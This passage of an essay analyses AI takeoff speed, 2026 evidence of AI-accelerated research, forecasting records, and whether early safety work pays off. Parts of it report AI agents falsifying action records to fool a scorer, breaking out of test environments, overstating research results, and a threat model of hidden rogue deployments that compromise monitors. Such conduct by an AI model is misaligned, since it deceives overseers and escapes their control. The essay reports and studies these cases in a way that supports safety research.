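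When general AI arrives and how fast it improves afterward are independent questions. Someone who expects it in 2060 might think it would outrun its makers within weeks, while someone who thinks it has already arrived might expect decades of gradual improvement. People use "timelines" for all of this, which causes confusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several meanings of the word, from the date when a system has some particular ability to the date when everyone is dead. The most important date for step 5 is what he calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It could pass well before any visible takeover.

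It would make sense to prepare now even if advanced AI were a long way off. Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), imagines that astronomers have found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start building a defence, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. Preparing for AI is harder in one respect, because its arrival date is unknown.

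### Good's feedback loop

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would be an intelligence explosion.

His argument establishes that there is a feedback loop, but not that the loop gets faster. Savings that earn compound interest are also in a feedback loop, yet they grow by the same percentage every year. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* examines the conditions under which a feedback loop produces accelerating growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish loops in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or builds more chips.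 The software loop leaves the least time for correction because it doesn't require building factories.

A simple model of the software loop needs two assumptions. AI does the research, so research speed is proportional to software ability. And each doubling of the total research ever done gives r doublings of ability. To double ability, the total must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the software doing that research is now twice as able, so it works twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

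2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r).

If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.7, each needs 2.69 times as much and takes 1.35 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in each case.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
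| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to only 41 months. Taken literally, the model predicts unlimited ability within that time. In reality, software would at some point reach a limit on how efficient it can be, so the model is useful for describing the start of an explosion but not for predicting where it would end.

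In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate r at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, as in their central estimate, but the range includes values well below and well above 1. In their model, an r of 1.2 produces a fairly gentle acceleration, so most of the reason for alarm has to come from something other than the central estimate.

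The time available to correct course depends on how long the first doubling takes. If automating research suddenly made it six times faster, every time in the table would shrink to a sixth, and ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take just over a year. Even at r = 0.7, where progress keeps slowing, the first four doublings would take 13 months and make software 16 times as capable. A low r rules out a runaway, but people could still face a year in which AI changed faster than they could check it. Davidson and Houlden think a software explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into one, with about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

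### What could slow the loop

David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do.

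The model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since r measures how much ability people get for their research. So this objection amounts to a claim that r is low or will fall as the field matures. A falling r is a bigger problem for forecasts of an explosion, because every estimate of r comes from past research and the model assumes a constant r for convenience.

Computing power is a separate limit, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and faster thinking doesn't supply more of them. If labour and computing power matter equally, research speed is proportional to the square root of each. With a fixed stock of chips, workers who are twice as able then speed up research by only √2, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ √2 times as long as the one before. When r is 2, that factor is 1, so the explosion in the top row of the table becomes steady growth, with a doubling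 every 12 months. Progress accelerates only if r is above 2.

That may be too pessimistic, because better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more of them. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) found possible ways around two bottlenecks: the computing power needed for experiments and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. They also thought the evidence on past research suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. It is hard to be more certain than that until somebody runs an AI laboratory without human researchers.

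### AI doing AI research in 2026

The best evidence on whether the loop has begun comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Anthropic's index of its models' combined scores on many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

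These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists more of METR's own caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

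Doubling the overall pace would be harder than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. She works at METR but took no part in this assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training, and only the improvement in algorithms had sped up. If algorithms had supplied half of the old progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra allows for two to three times. She then assumes, like the square-root model above, that labour and computing power matter equally in research, so labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers who work faster run out of easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to roughly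 ten times. She compares the result to a bubble in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the benefit of their latest internal model at about 12 times. METR considered the polls very weak evidence despite their striking agreement, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers a better question: what would they give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents are worth as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7, far less than 12. OpenAI's researchers use different models and may have been protecting their colleagues, which could explain some of the gap.

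Anthropic's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a six-level scale of automation, starting at zero, which Mint explains in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own models made these ratings by reading internal messages and documents, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

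Even if the 26% of tasks took people no time at all, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74) if everything else took as long as before. Much of the gain must come from the larger share of work that Claude and people do together. By the same arithmetic, if researchers still do at human speed work that used to take a tenth of their time, research will go less than ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes.

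Having good ideas may be one of those things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the agents' write-ups overstated what they had found. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar result in July. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the people who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

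AI agents are doing better at more routine research. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run but only 35% at launching one.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that tidy benchmarks have misled forecasters. Those benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's measurements. Kelly Hong (2026) found something similar in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Six models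 attempted tasks taken from the daily work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them top its index of benchmark scores.

Both sets of results could be right. AI can speed up a laboratory by taking over slow, routine work long before it can run the laboratory itself. But the model of Good's loop assumes that AI does all the research, and in late 2026 people still choose the problems and catch the mistakes. Cotra warns in a subtitle that superintelligence could be less than a year away "if acceleration compounds". Whether it compounds depends on whether AI takes over the remaining human work as fast as it took over the coding. Naam's evidence suggests that this will be slower than the benchmarks imply. But we can't infer much from that evidence about Anthropic, which has published less detailed data than OpenAI and whose unreleased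 models account for much of the acceleration METR found.

### How far to trust the forecasts

On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasts years earlier. All of the contributors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given even odds of it happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks.

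The main cause was METR's assessment. If AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, it has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's computer model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

The new forecast rests on several methods, most of which point to dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. One extrapolates the recent growth in models' judgement about which research to pursue, another extrapolates Anthropic's automation levels, and a third uses the trend in staff's reports of their own productivity. Nearly all the methods depend on data from one company, much of it self-reported or redacted, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. The model that gives February 2027 also gives a later date when Lifland and colleagues assume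 that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. By April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, a figure they later raised to 75%. By the end of 2026, the scenario had proved too fast on benchmarks and, if METR is right, five months too slow on how much AI would be speeding up research.

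Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he predicted that AI would score only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. By September, models had reached 94%.

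Two other reviews are more favorable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the median for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 percentage points too low. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast dangers from AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. This does not necessarily contradict Todd, who looked only at AI.

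All these reviews concern quantities that anyone can look up, such as a test score or a company's revenue. Nobody has a record of predicting superhuman AI researchers, because none have ever existed. A good record of predicting benchmark scores also counts for less if performance on benchmarks and performance on real work are diverging, as Naam argues. The reviews do justify suspicion of confident claims that nothing drastic can happen by 2028, since such claims have done badly. They give much less support to forecasts that name a particular month in 2027.

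Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He criticises plans that need more time than that, as well as plans that assume one will arrive in 2027 and have no fallback if it doesn't. Both criticisms seem right, given how uncertain the forecast is.

### Whether anyone would recognise the moment

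In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky begins with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that, besides evidence of a fire, people need to know that they can leave without looking foolish. When a fire alarm sounds, they know this because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too.

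He argued that general AI would have no such alarm. There would be many warning signs, but no single event after which sensible people would agree that it was time to act. Experts might not see it coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years, and two years later the brothers flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

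Russell tells a similar story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell uses the story against AI researchers who are sure that superhuman AI is impossible or very distant. He was particularly annoyed by an expert report on life in 2030 that said superhuman robots were probably not "even possible".

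The story is good evidence that experts can be wrong about what is possible, even the day before a breakthrough. It is weaker evidence that there would be no time to correct course afterwards. In 1933 Szilard had only an idea, and he didn't know which element would work. Turning it into a bomb took the discovery of fission in 1938 and an enormous wartime project that succeeded in 1945. Anyone who had taken him seriously in 1933 would have had nearly 12 years to prepare. Fast automated research might shorten that interval for AI, so the speed of growth matters as much as the surprise.

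Anthropic has since tried to build something like a fire alarm. Its safety policy sets a threshold called "dramatic acceleration", when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Before reaching that threshold, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and start monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for Good's loop.

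In August Anthropic said that it had not reached the threshold. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently" do so. Cotra read METR's assessment that same week and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. People therefore disagreed about whether it had been crossed, even with a written definition and unusually good access to the data. METR had also warned in May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that the company had overlooked in its argument the possibility of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated.

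People outside the companies would have had even less chance of noticing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. The steeper line appears once the unreleased models are added. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has worked with METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and thinks people should have believed what the companies were already telling them.)

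### Whether another warning will come

The July attack on Hugging Face was much easier to recognise than a bend in a graph. OpenAI invited Cotra and two other outside investigators to study it, and she found it worse than she had expected. She wrote in August that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Mother Jones also quotes her as doubting that people would get another warning shot before it was too late.

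Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" was a comparison of how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived, not a probability. She thought another jump of the same size could motivate agents to set up a lasting rogue deployment, a group of agents running inside the company without its knowledge. She expected agents to be capable of this within about six months, by early 2027. Takeover would come later, if at all. The hidden agents might first recruit newer models and compromise the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same models.

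Each link in that chain could fail. For instance, a company might find the hidden agents, or newer models might refuse to join them. Her point about warnings depends much less on the later links. The agents in July had found ways to falsify records of their actions, but they did it to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents trying to hide from people could use the same methods, and a company that found such agents might not disclose it.

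The investigation showed how hard the next one could be. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Greenblatt, another of the three, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change.

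### What the warnings of 2026 changed

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued for the gradualist view in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He wrote that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, the weaker systems should also fail first, while the damage is still limited and people can learn from the failures.

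Weaker systems did fail visibly first, as gradualists predicted, but the people in charge did not learn enough from this to prevent a larger failure in July. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1* reports that OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environments several times before then. METR had also warned more generally, in its first Frontier Risk Report (summarised in its *Progress Report* for March to June), that agents inside the leading companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. OpenAI nevertheless left a model unsupervised for a week in July with its cybersecurity safeguards lowered.

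The economic sign hasn't appeared either. To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by about 19% a year, roughly three times as fast as in the best years of the postwar boom. AI's strongest effects may be showing up first inside the companies that make it, where they would barely affect economic statistics. Christiano no longer finds gradualism comforting. Mowshowitz reports that in November, Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

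After the attack in July, OpenAI paused some training, and employees across the industry signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. OpenAI's researchers had already been spending more time on safety, and the increase sped up after the attack. Their documented weeks of safety work grew by 77% between January and September. In the autumn, the company withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #188*, and the heads of the big technology companies signed a "morally binding" safety accord at the White House. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported that OpenAI would also let outside evaluators work inside the company.

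This is more than Yudkowsky's essay would lead one to expect. A company that withdraws a finished model gives up revenue. After July, the heads of rival companies could also call for a slower pace without looking foolish, which is much of what a fire alarm is for. But President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Shirin Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The accord is only morally binding, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

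The response also had little visible effect on the pace of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed in October, three months after the attack and a month after the company's chief executive called for everyone to slow down. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

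## Whether work done in advance pays off

If people may have little time to correct a dangerous system, it seems sensible to start work before it exists. This advice, step 6 of the argument, assumes people can do useful work on machines they have never seen. Some of the best-known AI researchers have denied this for more than a decade. By late 2026, enough of the early work had succeeded or failed to test their view.

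### The objection that it is too early

Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of the objection. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may colonise Mars one day, he argued, and pollution there may be killing them centuries later, but nobody can do anything productive about it now. He was still making the comparison in March 2016, when Higginbotham (2016) quoted it in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

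Ng claimed that the danger is remote, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he could not see how to work on it productively, because human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His evidence was that translation programs had processed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than a person. The second claim could be true even if the danger were close.

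Yann LeCun has argued most forcefully that it is too early to work on making advanced AI safe. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he compared this work to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. In a longer version, quoted in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he expects AI to become safe through repeated refinement, as cars and aircraft did. He says mistakes along the way may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. He thinks that debating AI safety before somebody has a half-credible design is like debating the sex of angels.

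Early work may also take time and money from problems that already exist. An essay in *Scientific American* accused AI companies of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) takes the existential threat seriously but argues that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent risks.

The part of this complaint that concerns public opinion has not been well supported by evidence. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, but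 did not consistently reduce their worry about present harms, which remained greater than their worry about existential ones. One experiment found a borderline drop in how serious people thought present harms would be, but a larger one did not replicate it.

People's opinions just after reading a headline can't show how regulators spend their time. An expert who is studying superintelligence is certainly not studying biased hiring software at the same time. But only about 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2018, so the field can't have taken much away from other work.

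### The asteroid reply and what it leaves out

Stuart Russell answers Ng's claim about distance with the example of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. He argues that when people should start preparing depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger comes. Russell also thinks overpopulation on Mars is a false comparison, because nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars, while companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He prefers to compare AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

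*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) works through Ng's comparison with numbers. Suppose 100 colonists settle on Mars, their population doubles every 20 years, and the planet can support 10 billion people. If they start worrying only when Mars is three-quarters full, more than five centuries will have passed and they will have about eight years left to prepare. (The FAQ gives six years out of 464, but its assumptions imply 8.3 out of 532.) The FAQ also concedes that if AI improved slowly over many decades, planning now would be as silly as Ng said, because later generations would have far more resources.

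Real asteroid defence supports Russell's point about how long preparation takes. Chevalier recounts in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that the US Congress told NASA in 2005 to find most large asteroids near Earth, but provided little money at first. Serious work on deflecting one began in 2015. Although the physics was centuries old, NASA took another seven years to change an asteroid's path for the first time, in 2022.

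The asteroid comparison's reliance on familiar physics is also its greatest weakness. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit decades ahead, and engineers know what would alter it. Nobody in 2014 could describe the AI systems of 2026 in comparable detail, so the comparison doesn't answer LeCun's objection.

The history of jet aircraft provides a better reply to LeCun. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight because repeated changes in cabin pressure had cracked the metal. Engineers had been studying metal fatigue since the 19th century, when railway axles kept snapping, and that knowledge helped investigators find the cause. Some of the research that made jets safe was therefore older than the jet engine. But it had not prevented the crashes, and LeCun is right that much of what engineers needed to know came from building and flying aircraft. An editor's note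 in TIME's *Yann LeCun* adds that thousands of passengers died during this trial and error. LeCun's comparison is reassuring only if AI failures stay small enough for people to learn from them.

### A worked example

Suppose a solution needs ten years of work in which each stage depends on the one before, and dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 30 years. People who start now have a two-in-three chance of finishing in time, because they will succeed if AI arrives in the last 20 of those years. In general, if they finish in year F, their chance of being in time is 1 − F/30, so each year of delay lowers it by 3.3 percentage points.

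| Plan | Year of completion | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 10 | 67% |
| Start now, but half of the first decade's work is wasted | 15 | 50% |
| Start now, but nine-tenths of the first decade's work is wasted | 19 | 37% |
| Start in 10 years | 20 | 33% |
| Start in 10 years, with tools that halve the work | 15 | 50% |
| Start in 10 years, with ten times as many people sharing the work equally | 11 | 63% |

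Starting now is better than waiting even when most of the early work is wasted, because some of it is still useful. But if nine-tenths is wasted, a decade of effort raises the chance of success by only about three percentage points.

The work also has to be sequential. If ten times as many people could do it in a tenth of the time, those who waited would do almost as well as those who started now, and would know more about the systems they were working on. Better tools would also reduce the advantage of starting early. If half of the first decade's work would be wasted, someone who expects the second decade's researchers to need less than five years should wait.

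An early start changes the outcome only if AI arrives after the early starters finish but before the late starters would have, which here means between years 10 and 20. Ng would have given arrival in that period almost no probability, because he expected AI to take centuries. Someone who expected AI within five years would also rule it out, because no ten-year project could finish in time. The case for starting early therefore depends on the chance that AI arrives within that decade, which can be substantial even if the most likely date is much later.

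The example also treats an unfinished solution as worthless. If partial solutions help, an early start is worth more than the table suggests. And the example assumes that safety work doesn't affect when AI arrives, which the history of the field gives reason to doubt.

### Which work suits which date

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), considered which kinds of work gain from an early start. The main reason he gives for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years on one AI safety problem, then discover it was the wrong problem or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought research this specific might easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

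Ord thought other work was worth more if people did it early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if somebody corrects its course soon. Training is useful for longer when it comes early in a career, and an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord was least certain about his last reason, that some work has to be done in stages, like building a skyscraper. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, so the ten years in the worked example may overstate the head start in Russell's favor.

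Survey respondents at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040 or 2050. Ord therefore advised spending the next decade mainly on setting direction and building the field, and leaving more of the specific research for later.

In a later addendum, Ord credited Owen Cotton-Barratt with an important reason to do some specific research early. If AI arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on the problem, so each extra year of research will matter more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives after researchers have done only 500 years of work in total, and a 90% chance that it arrives after 50,000. If the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total, a year of research now is worth about 12 times as much as a year done late, because it helps in both cases and helps most in the first. That would roughly cancel Ord's tenfold penalty for working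 too soon.

Rules and institutions face a similar problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). LeCun could cite the early lack of knowledge, and Russell could cite the later difficulty of control.

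Generative AI has followed the pattern so far. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that companies released the technology faster than governments made policy, and that many of its risks became apparent only after wide use.

Collingridge did not think control was hopeless, and he recommended keeping several options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes and making reversible decisions. Early AI policy that followed this advice would create the ability to act, for example by requiring companies to report incidents, and avoid detailed rules about how to build a system. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book, describes a compatible approach. Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques and proposes focusing on capabilities. For example, a rule about systems that can break into computer networks would still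 apply if somebody found a new way to build them.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Governments have controlled pollution from many new products because the chemistry was already familiar. Nuclear power and civil aviation were less well understood, but technically competent organisations ran them from a limited number of sites and could build in several layers of protection. The article says risks are much harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined, as those of general AI are. But only a few companies can train the most powerful models at present, so governments have some of the advantages they had with nuclear power. They will lose those advantages if many more developers become able to train such models.

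### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate how much reducing the risk is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head.

People should spend that much only if spending reduces the risk. Jones's central case has a one-off extinction risk of 1% at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Even with these limits, the model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

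Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero.

Roughly, spending nothing is best when e × T × W is less than 1, where e is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. The central case gives ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and spending nothing would be best despite a 1% chance of extinction.

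In Jones's model, Ng and LeCun's objection applies to the effectiveness of early work. If that work achieves almost nothing, even a serious danger does not justify paying for it. The model cannot settle how effective early work would be, because its figures for effectiveness are guesses.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to pay attention to a small risk and a good answer to critics who dismiss it as unproven, but it doesn't show that any particular project would reduce the risk.

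Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk. The research field could not quickly put anything close to that much to good use, because training people takes years. His call for more spending is easier to defend than the amount. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without any special concern for the distant future.

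Governments rarely follow such analysis. Chevalier estimates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark, even though only 9% of American adults oppose the programme. She suspects countries hope to benefit from one another's spending, and expects the problem to be worse for AI because a country that holds back also gives up profits.

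### What the early work produced

Defenders of early work often say it would be worth doing even if the catastrophe never came. Three research programmes that began before 2020 offer a test of this claim.

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which showed how to train systems on people's judgements instead of a written formula. One person spent less than an hour making about 900 choices between pairs of short clips, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from those choices.

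Five years later, OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, relied on the same method.

In 2017 nobody had anything like ChatGPT, yet research on simulated robots and Atari games produced a method that later worked on it. This is the clearest evidence against LeCun's turbojet argument. The research also proved useful even though no catastrophe occurred. It is less clear whether it reduced the danger, because human approval is also a proxy for what people want. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object came from the same line of work, and companies still struggle with models that flatter their users.

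MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had much less success. Its researchers hoped to understand the mathematics of reasoning and goals well enough to design a safe system from first principles. They produced some admired theory, including a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and his co-authors looked for a goal that would let people switch an agent off without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the shutdown. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

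At the end of 2020, Soares reported that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had not published most of that work, so outsiders can't judge how close it came. MIRI's older theory, at least, looks like a case of Ord's nearsightedness. It suited systems that people would design piece by piece, but companies trained enormous networks that nobody fully understands. Researchers still use the term "corrigibility" from that theory and the list of requirements that came with it, but this is little to show for two decades of work. MIRI's leaders now argue that only a halt would be enough.

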